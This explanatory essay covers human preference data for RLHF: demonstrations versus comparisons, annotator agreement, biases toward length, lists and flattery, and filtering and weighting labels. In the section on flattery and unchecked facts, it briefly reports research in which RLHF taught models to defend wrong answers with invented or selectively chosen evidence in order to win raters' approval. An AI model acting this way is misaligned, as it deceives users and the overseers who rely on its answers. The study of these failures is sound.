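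Most of the difference seems to come from comparisons that annotators made to evaluate finished models. The labels that Stiennon and colleagues list for training their final reward model add up to 64,709, almost exactly the smaller figure. In its notes on the data, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), OpenAI explains that the release also includes evaluation data and that the later batches are mainly for evaluation. A copy on a data-sharing site, Baselight's *OpenAI Summarization Corpus*, has 92,858 comparisons in its training file and 86,086 in its validation file, or 178,944 in total. That is about 2,300 more than Meta's figure, and the cause of this gap is unclear.

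Even the training file in that copy has more comparisons than OpenAI reports using for training, probably because OpenAI assigns the training and validation labels to Reddit posts rather than to individual comparisons. A comparison made for evaluation can therefore be labeled "train" if its post was in the training set. If so, annotators made more comparisons to test models than to train them, and a cost estimate based only on the comparisons used for training could miss more than half of the work.

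### What developers disclose now

Much less information is public about recent datasets. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections made for training models. One obstacle is that vendors' default contract terms often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data. Many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human comparisons.

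Lambert also notes that the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. His example of a leading model's collection schedule is still Llama 2's 14 batches from 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading developers now collect more human comparisons than Meta did then or far fewer.

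## Is annotators' time better spent writing answers or comparing them?

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 after 27,540 and then gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. Many of its researchers initially preferred demonstrations because a written response gives the model a target at every token. They changed their minds when reinforcement learning on comparisons worked well for the time and money it took.

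A small check contributed to the decision. Meta's researchers compared the annotators' responses in 180 demonstrations with responses from the fine-tuned model, and found the model's were often competitive. The sample was small, and Meta didn't publish a win rate. Still, if a model already writes about as well as its annotators, it can learn little from more of their demonstrations. Annotators can still compare two of the model's own responses and pick the better one.

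The general argument for comparisons makes three claims:

- Judging a response is easier than writing one, so annotators get through more in an hour.
- A model that learns by imitation can't do much better than its writers, and it also learns from their worst work.
- People can recognise a better response than they could write, so comparisons can take a model past its annotators.

### Is judging easier than writing?

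For some tasks, comparing answers clearly takes less time than writing them. One of Meta's sample demonstrations is a rhyming poem about the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. Most people could choose between two such poems much faster than they could write one.

Many demonstrations take little time to write, however. Half of the InstructGPT demonstrations for prompts that annotators wrote themselves were 18 tokens or shorter. Labeling a tweet "Positive" takes no longer than choosing between two labels. Comparisons also get slower as responses get longer, because a careful annotator has to read both and check their facts.

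Published prices suggest a smaller difference than the argument implies. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, so a demonstration would cost 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a comparison. The demonstration estimate comes from a 2021 paper about language benchmarks, so it probably refers to fairly short texts, and specialist writing would cost much more. But comparisons can be expensive too. The outside estimates for Llama 2, with its long conversations, work out to between $5.64 and $17.60 per comparison.

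A comparison is probably somewhat cheaper than a demonstration in many projects, but not ten times cheaper, and it contains at most one bit of information. The better use of annotators' time depends on how much an hour of each kind of work improves the finished model, which the price per record doesn't measure.

### What a model learns from imperfect writers

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project is the best early evidence that imitating demonstrations can only make a model so good. Its demonstrations were about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and some were poor. One 20-year-old man asked for tips before his first ever date, but his summary misleadingly called it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship". Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.

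The results fit this account. Annotators gave 23% of the Reddit users' summaries a perfect score for overall quality. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate those summaries did almost as well, with perfect scores for 20% of its summaries. After RLHF, a model of the same size got perfect scores for 45%.

A supervised model trained to imitate human-written summaries did worse than a much smaller RLHF model. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, but preferred those of a supervised model ten times that size only 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised training was due to the RLHF model's longer summaries.

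Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the supervised model's probabilities could measure summary quality. When annotators compared two summaries from the RLHF models, they preferred the one the supervised model rated as more probable no more than half the time, which is no better than chance. They agreed with the reward model 62% of the time. So among good summaries, closer resemblance to what a Reddit user would write did not indicate higher quality.

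But these writers were unpaid, and a developer can find better ones. Meta began its fine-tuning for Llama 2 with publicly available demonstrations, then got notably better results by setting aside millions of examples from outside sources and using several thousand from its own vendors. It also found that demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models. Better writers therefore raise the limit on how well the model can perform, but Meta's researchers argued that a limit remains, because even proficient annotators vary and a model trained on their work learns from their weaker responses too.

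### Can annotators reward responses they couldn't write?

In 2022, Anthropic tested its model's responses against those of professional writers, whom it hired separately from its annotators to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the final assistant response from each conversation and had the model write 17 replacements. They chose the one that the reward model ranked in the middle, to avoid using the model's best work. Annotators then compared it with the writer's response.

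The annotators preferred the model about 57% of the time according to the introduction to Bai and colleagues' paper, or 56% according to its detailed results. A second model, trained only to be helpful, won 51% of the time, which is roughly a draw. Anthropic had not fine-tuned either model on human-written responses, so neither reached this level by imitating paid writers, though both had learned a great deal from human text in pretraining.

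Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", and that many of the conversations were unrealistic because nobody would get much practical value from that kind of help. They expected they could easily find questions that people would answer better than the models, and believed their models still fell well short of a sophisticated human assistant. The comparison also favoured the models because the judges came from the pool of annotators whose choices had trained the models, as in OpenAI's 2020 evaluation.

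Comparisons can train a model to write better answers than its annotators could, but not reliably once the annotators can no longer judge those answers. In one test conversation, a user asked about the origin of the word "gaol", an old spelling of "jail", and the model gave a fluent answer with some subtle mistakes that most readers would have had trouble noticing without a reference book. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback no longer penalises errors properly once they become subtle enough.

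### The missing equal-cost test

None of these results shows that comparing answers was a better use of annotators' time than writing them. In the OpenAI experiment, the supervised and RLHF models both learned from free Reddit summaries, but only the RLHF models also benefited from thousands of hours of paid work. A fair test would have been to pay annotators to write excellent summaries for a similar number of hours, then train a supervised model on those summaries.

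Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say such a baseline would have been too expensive. If a careful summary takes five minutes, annotators could have written 24,000 in 2,000 hours, all better than the average Reddit user's. Nobody knows whether a model trained on those summaries would have beaten the 61% result.

Raghavendra and colleagues came closer to an equal-budget test in 2025. They tested small open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on four tasks: summarization, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school maths. For each task, they split a budget of between 100 and 20,000 examples in five ways, from all demonstrations to all comparisons. They trained each model on the demonstrations first and then on the comparisons, usually with DPO. The project took more than 1,000 training runs.

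With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons did better, and the best mixtures often contained more comparisons than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did about as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. If a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, the smaller dataset costs less than a fifth as much as the larger one.

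In these budgets, every example cost the same, so Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated some of the results for other prices. They tried prices ranging from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a comparison to one fifth as much. At most prices, it was best to collect some demonstrations first and spend most of the money on comparisons. Demonstrations alone were better when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

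This is useful evidence for dividing the budget, but it doesn't supply OpenAI's missing baseline. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated the spending with existing datasets and examples generated by GPT-4o, and they didn't time any annotators. For summarization, the demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries, while the comparisons came from OpenAI's carefully trained annotators. Comparisons may have done well on that task partly because they were produced with more care.

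### How many demonstrations are enough?

InstructGPT provided early evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections that add written instructions to existing language-processing datasets. They used about a million examples from each, compared with 12,725 demonstrations for InstructGPT. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

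InstructGPT also had RLHF, so its demonstrations alone would have produced lower win rates than these. OpenAI's SFT model, which had no RLHF, allows a less direct comparison. On a seven-point scale, annotators rated the FLAN and T0 models about as highly as plain GPT-3 with a good prefix, and they preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 with the prefix. So about 13,000 demonstrations apparently improved responses to customers' requests more than a million public examples did.

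The likely reason is that the public examples covered different tasks from the ones customers requested. Only 3.5% of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data asked for classification, a common task in language-processing research, while almost half asked for new text.

*LIMA* (2023) took the idea much further, with a dataset of just 1,000 prompts and responses. Some came from question-and-answer forums, and people wrote others for the dataset. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The paper's "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to fine-tune a model.

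One of Meta's experiments fits the hypothesis well. The company collected 1,000 demonstrations about time, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. Each included the supposed date of the question. Researchers then tested the fine-tuned model by hand on dozens of examples and found that it consistently organised its knowledge by date. A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model modern history, so they must mostly have taught it how to use what it already knew.

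The hypothesis holds up less well on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used Llama 3 8B to compare LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same number from a single task. The task-specific examples did much better on maths problems and on questions that require combining several facts, so 1,000 general examples aren't enough for everything. But instead of teaching the model new mathematics, the task-specific examples may have taught it to write out its steps, which is also a matter of format.

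*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews later research and takes a position between the two. Much of the difference between a pretrained model and an assistant lies in a narrow range of stylistic tokens, which careful data selection or even a short prompt can change. Reasoning ability may be less superficial. Developers therefore have more reason to be confident that a small set of examples will give a model the right tone than that it will teach the model to produce good reasoning traces, the long workings a model writes before its answer.

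A small dataset can also make a capable model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons, first by imitating the winning summaries and then with DPO. Before training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 examples, the figure fell to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a few examples can damage an existing skill before there are enough to improve it. The drop may also be partly because many of the winning summaries came from OpenAI's much older models, and imitating a weaker writer tends to make a model worse.

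### Why it can help to train a judge first

Demonstrations can teach format with little annotation, but that doesn't explain why reinforcement learning on comparisons adds so much afterwards. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF's success is odd from the point of view of information theory. Once annotators have made their choices, no later step adds information about what people prefer, and training a reward model can lose some of it. The assistant then writes new responses, but the same reward model scores them. DPO, which trains on the choices directly, should therefore do at least as well as RLHF.

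They first proved that in an idealised case, the two methods produce the same model. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as a language model can through its own probabilities. The reward that best fits the annotators' choices can then be written as the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the model that DPO would have found. Reinforcement learning looks for the best model under that reward. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula behind DPO gives:

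$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

The normalising sum $Z(x)$ is 1 here because the probabilities under $\pi$ already add up to 1. Reinforcement learning produces the same model as DPO, but less directly.

Swamy and colleagues got a different result in real training, using OpenAI's summary comparisons and the small Pythia models. In the direct method, they trained a model with DPO on the annotators' choices. In the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same choices ranked them. They then used DPO to train the model on the top and bottom summaries as a new comparison. Both methods started from the same model and made the same number of updates. GPT-4o judged the results, and the method with fresh summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed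 about the same when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons.

Further tests did not support several explanations. If the extra summaries only made training easier, adding more should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. The advantage also didn't depend on the reward model having seen summaries from many different models. A second round of training on fresh summaries still improved the model when all of the original comparisons used summaries from a single model.

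Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If a network can learn the simple judging rule from fewer examples, reinforcement learning can restrict its search to models that do well under some simple rule. DPO has to search all possible models, including many that fit the comparisons by accident.

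This is the claim that judging is easier than writing, applied to networks instead of people. It has some support. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the summarizer, and a much larger one did no better. InstructGPT had done something similar in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to help train a 175-billion-parameter assistant.

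If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. They first asked for summaries of only two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. Training on fresh summaries then gained at most about one percentage point. The advantage also disappeared when they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary matches the wording of a human-written one. To predict that score, a reward model has to learn the human-written summary of every post, and a model that had learned those summaries could generate them directly.

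These are good tests because the predictions could easily have failed, but they cover only one kind of task and small models, and GPT-4o was the judge in most of the experiments. Both methods learned from comparisons, so the results are more informative about how to use comparisons than about whether to collect them. Swamy and colleagues note that a developer can also train a reward model on demonstrations, and cite work in which this did better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Part of the advantage usually credited to comparisons may therefore come from training a reward model first.

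### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

OpenAI's 2020 models provide some evidence on training with human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues tested models trained only on Reddit posts by having them summarize news articles. The RLHF models did much better than those trained to imitate Reddit summaries. The largest RLHF model did nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long.

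The RLHF models may have generalized better to news because annotators' choices taught them to cover the important points accurately, which is useful in any summary. Imitation would also have taught models how Reddit users write, which doesn't help with summarizing news. But the RLHF models again drew on far more paid work, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning generalizes better from the same amount of human effort.

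More recent evidence comes mostly from tasks where a program checks the answers. Swamy and colleagues cite Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning's advantage extends to unfamiliar cases in reasoning tasks with images. The program doesn't miss subtle errors the way an annotator does, so such results may make reinforcement learning look better than it would with human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that reward models are dependable far from their training data, because over-optimization is a persistent problem.

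### When each kind of data pays

Annotators' time is better spent on demonstrations first, because comparisons are a slow way to teach a model a format it rarely uses. Raghavendra and colleagues instructed a pretrained Llama model to solve maths problems step by step in a set format, and it often gave only a word or a phrase. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it showed some of its working but still didn't follow the format. Spending a tenth of the same budget on demonstrations before the comparisons fixed this, and small amounts of supervised fine-tuning improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15% to 20%. The likely cause is DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which discourages the model from writing out its steps if it hardly ever did so before.

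If a project can afford only a few hundred examples, its annotators' time is probably best spent entirely on writing answers. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the 2025 results suggest moving most of the budget to comparisons, with perhaps three comparisons for every demonstration. That ratio is only a starting point, because it comes from small models and depends on local prices. The gain also varies by task, and in maths the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

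Meta's check of 180 examples suggests a more direct way to decide when to switch from writing to comparing. A developer can ask annotators to write new responses and have other people compare them blind with the model's own. While the annotators clearly win, the model can still learn by imitating their writing. When they stop winning, the developer can either move them to comparisons or hire better writers. A specialist whose answers still beat the model's may be worth paying to write long after general annotators' answers have stopped winning.

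Training on comparisons can also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took about 320 GPU-days, although DPO needs much less. Models can now also produce preference data in place of annotators. Banerjee and colleagues found in their helpfulness tests that model-made preference data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both.

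Comparing answers is a poor use of annotators' time when they can't tell which one is better. If checking an answer means solving the problem again, judging takes as long as writing, and annotators who skip the check will prefer whichever answer sounds right. The developer then needs annotators who know the subject and have time to check, or an automatic test, such as checking against a known final answer.

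## How reliable are annotators' choices?

A basic test of annotators is to give two people the same comparison and see whether they pick the same response. The agreement rate is how often they do. The early projects reported these rates:

| Project | Who chose | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, cheerful continuations | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
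| | Researcher and annotator | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who made training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
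| | Two annotators who did not | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic 2022 | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The main text of Ziegler and colleagues gives 38% and 46% as the 2019 rates of agreement between researchers and annotators, but their appendix gives the same numbers for pairs of annotators. The rates above follow the appendix, which lists every pairing with its margin of error. For InstructGPT, the correction assumes that the published rates refer to pairs of responses.

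### Why the rates can't be ranked

Two people who guess will match half the time when there are two options, but only a quarter of the time when there are four. The last column adjusts for this, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

After the correction, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about as well in 2019 (61% uncorrected) as in 2020 (73% uncorrected). The two projects differed much more in how well annotators agreed with the researchers. That corrected agreement rose from about 0.2 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020.

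Even the corrected figures depend heavily on which responses people compared. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a person's, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF model. That difference is about as large as the one between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 77%. The 77% also covers only summaries by one small supervised model and excludes every comparison on which either person was indifferent.

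Bai and colleagues based Anthropic's rate on about 320 comparisons. They suspected that these were unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Anthropic's annotators could also ask the model for help with anything, whereas the 2020 project had a single task with detailed instructions.

Annotators who agree more often are not necessarily more skilled. The InstructGPT annotators who made no training data had not taken OpenAI's screening test, but they agreed with each other more often than the screened group did. They may have judged easier pairs. Annotators can also agree on a bad choice, as OpenAI's did in 2019 when they favoured copied sentences.

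### Slips, carelessness and real differences

An agreement rate shows how often annotators disagree, but not why. Suppose two annotators compare the Moon responses, and one of them picks the lecture about Newton and Einstein. That person may have clicked the wrong button, skimmed both texts, or read carefully and decided that a dull answer is better for a child than a false one. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. But a developer can correct for a wrong click by collecting more labels, should retrain or replace an annotator who skims, and should keep the considered judgment in the data.

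Stiennon and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether annotators disagree because many comparisons are toss-ups. Their annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which would happen if 44% of comparisons were obvious and annotators chose at random on the other 56%. Asking three people and taking the majority would then be no better than asking one, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

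Agreement would also be 72% if each person independently picked the more popular summary 83% of the time. In that case, the majority of three annotators should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time. The measured rate was 77%, up from 72% for single annotators. So most comparisons probably had one summary that a large group would favour, although we can't tell from this calculation why the minority chose differently.

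Some of the disagreement came from things people had missed. When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Persuasion or politeness may explain part of that rise, but it seems unlikely that discussion would resolve so many firm differences in taste.

Ambiguous tasks also make careless annotators harder to detect, because their choices can't easily be told apart from honest disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues noted that each of the four summaries an annotator chose from usually had some fault, so even a conscientious annotator had to decide which fault mattered least. They suggested asking annotators to describe a summary's problems or correct the summary. Two people who name different problems can still agree that both are real.

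Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some choices express no preference. Behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly cancel out, so these annotators' choices leaned in some direction. The remaining votes may not be more genuine, however, since removing annotators also changes whose values count.

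### Errors that don't average out

Random errors do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose 80% of careful readers prefer one response, and one recorded choice in five is flipped by accident. The preferred response is still chosen in 68% of the records. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between the two responses' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but their order stays the same. A habit that annotators share does more damage, because the reward model learns it more precisely as more data is collected.

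Annotators' best-documented habit is preferring longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. Guessing would match 50%, so the preference is modest, and some of it is reasonable because longer answers can be more complete. But RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight preference.

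Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such habits from real quality in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers, changing one feature and keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, an answer about exercise was a plain sentence in one version and a numbered list in the other. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three people judging each pair.

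Overall, people leaned slightly against these features. The average correlation between a feature and their choices was -0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. The exception was lists, which people liked about as much as the reward models did.

The reward models were trained on a public collection of several preference datasets, and that data also favored lists and jargon. When only one of two responses used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also be better informed, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake, but a reward model can still learn to reward the terms themselves.

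People probably chose more carefully in the controlled test than they would in routine annotation work. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and paid them about $15 an hour. Each person had to give a written reason for every choice and could make at most three judgments per study. An annotator making the hundredth comparison of the day may rely more on superficial features.

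### Flattery and unchecked facts

Findings on flattery seem to conflict. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

The two results may concern different things. The controlled test used generated opinions, so the judges were reading flattery aimed at someone else, and some of it was crude, such as praise for an "insightful question". In datasets such as Anthropic's, the person choosing had also written the message, and people probably find agreement with their own opinions harder to resist than compliments to a stranger.

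Confident errors are a problem because many readers don't detect them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart. People did care about accuracy once they knew the truth, as their trust rose by 0.45 points when they were told an answer was correct and fell by 1.42 when they were told it was wrong. These participants rated single answers, and comparing two may make an error easier to notice, especially if the answers contradict each other.

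Bai and colleagues did not expect Anthropic's annotators to do much fact-checking, and the annotators often preferred responses with dead links. Anthropic's reward model also gave a much higher score to a fluent, detailed but wrong answer about how US presidential elections work than to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The wrong answer said that there were 270 electors in all, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. This may not be entirely the annotators' fault, because researchers had written both answers and the reward model had been trained only on text from models.

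Models can learn to exploit this weakness during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes research in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. People approved of the models' answers more often, but the correctness of the answers barely changed.

### Whose preferences?

Even perfectly careful choices would reflect the preferences of the particular people who made them. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, and they don't claim that their annotators, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

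They also doubt that developers should always train models to match the average annotator's preferences. When a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. Developers could also train models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, although such a model could still affect people outside the group that chose it.

OpenAI tested reward models on annotators whose choices were not in the models' training data. These annotators and the ones who produced the training data all belonged to the same team of about 40, so the test can't measure how much people in other countries would disagree.

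Annotators' attitudes can affect their labels even when a question has a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those with more negative attitudes towards AI changed more of the suggested labels, including more of the correct ones. More than half of the annotators didn't take part in the attitude survey, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But a developer who hires mainly AI enthusiasts may get systematically different data from one who hires mainly sceptics.

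### Better instructions, more labels and filtering

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into helping annotators before they chose. New annotators practised on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and for some of these they were immediately shown the researchers' choice and the reason for it. Later, annotators wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once a reader knows what the summary is supposed to mean. The researchers didn't measure the effect of each step separately.

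Asking three people instead of one raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the work. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

Discarding labels was less successful. Removing the annotators who agreed least with others did not improve OpenAI's reward model. Labels that annotators marked as uncertain were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. This fits the earlier point about random error, since a noisy label still contains some information.

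NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) describes how about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. The vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice and removed annotators it didn't trust. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

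The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and better checks, and then to 0.791 after a final round of filtering.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons of the same responses, on a scale from -3 to 3. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.878 for the ones kept after filtering. Much of that rise was inevitable, because the filtering kept only the three most similar choices for each pair. It also removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and another 22% on which the choices averaged about zero. The 0.489 is the better measure of how well annotators agreed, because the 0.878 excludes the most contested cases, and people may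 have had good reasons to disagree about some of them.

The HelpSteer2 ratings made good training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on each of four datasets, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each time. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for OpenAssistant's data, 73.9% for Anthropic's and 66.1% for the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 also contained responses from stronger models, so careful labeling probably explains only part of the gap.

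The number of labels per comparison helps reconcile OpenAI's and NVIDIA's experiences. When each comparison has a single label, deleting the label deletes the comparison. NVIDIA had extra labels, so it could discard many and still keep most of its prompts.

The correlation between a response's verbosity and its helpfulness rating also fell, from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Annotators may have become more careful, or the stronger models may have padded their answers less.

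### Do written reasons help?

NVIDIA's annotators also explained each preference in writing, which in principle provides far more information than the choice alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested whether this helps by training one model to write an explanation before naming the better response, and another to name it straight away. The first scored 88.1% on RewardBench and the second 90.0%. Ordinary reward models, which give each response a score, did better than both, reaching up to 94.1%.

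The explanations therefore didn't help as training text. Asking for them could still make annotators think harder, and it gives reviewers something to check, but this experiment didn't test either benefit.

Another remedy is to add comparisons in which the response with an unwanted feature, such as jargon, loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing one. Training reward models on these pairs reduced how often they disagreed with the majority of human judges from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method worked well for vagueness and jargon, but for flattery the disagreement rate rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favored flattering responses less than people did, so the extra training moved them further from human choices.

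### Weighting annotators by reliability

Instead of removing weak annotators, a developer can give their labels less influence. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks where annotators pick from a fixed list of $K$ labels. Each annotator $i$ has a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which the software learns along with the model's weights. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.) The method treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

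$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt}, i) = \beta_i\, p(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt}) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

Suppose an annotator picks one of three possible labels, and the model gives that label a probability of 5%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the two terms are 0.045 and 0.033. The first is 57% of the total, so the label moves the model 57% as much as it would in ordinary training. If the reliability is 0.1, the terms are 0.005 and 0.3, so the method treats the label as almost certainly a guess and gives it less than 2% of its usual influence.

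Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real annotators. On the three where annotators varied widely in quality, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 tests, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one test, on spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4% with only one label per comment. Majority voting can't help when each comment has a single label, and with several labels it sometimes reduced accuracy. On a related task with three labels per item, training on the majority's choice gave 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for training on every label separately.

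Most developers would probably see smaller gains, because Ghiasvand and colleagues chose the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which exaggerated the differences in quality between annotators. On the fourth dataset, where trained annotators were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

These tasks also differ greatly from preference comparisons, which usually have two options and often no correct answer. With only two options, it is hard for the software to distinguish a reliable annotator from a lucky guesser. On one simulated two-choice task, it estimated a reliability of 0.28 for an annotator whose true reliability was 0.9. Where there is no correct answer, a method like this might also treat unusual taste as guessing.

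*BA-DPO* (2026) separates out differences in taste by estimating how strongly each annotator favours a feature such as length. Both approaches require a record of who made each choice. The datasets used for earlier length corrections did not have one.

### Errors in demonstrations

Demonstrations are harder to check in bulk. Two good annotators will almost never write the same response, so differences aren't a sign of error and there is no agreement rate to calculate. REALM doesn't directly apply either, because its formula needs a short list of possible labels and the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. Someone has to read each demonstration and judge it. Annotators can do this by rating demonstrations alongside model responses, as they did for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, where people had written 5.9% of the responses.

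Some projects save time by having annotators correct a model's draft. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who checked AI suggestions showed a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Those annotators were correcting labels rather than prose, but a long draft gives people even more reason to leave errors uncorrected.

An annotator can also submit a chatbot's answer as their own. The developer then pays for human writing but trains on the chatbot's text, including its mistakes and mannerisms. If the chatbot is weaker than the model being trained, imitating it can make that model worse, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Training on the chatbot's text also carries a legal risk, because many AI companies' terms forbid using their models' responses to develop competing models.

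Fluent chatbot text is difficult to recognise, and common checks are designed to catch automated submissions rather than annotators who use chatbots. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers hired annotators on Prolific and had Mandarin speakers write out a sentence by hand, because bot submissions were especially common in that language. This check can block a bot, but an annotator can pass it and still use a chatbot for the task.

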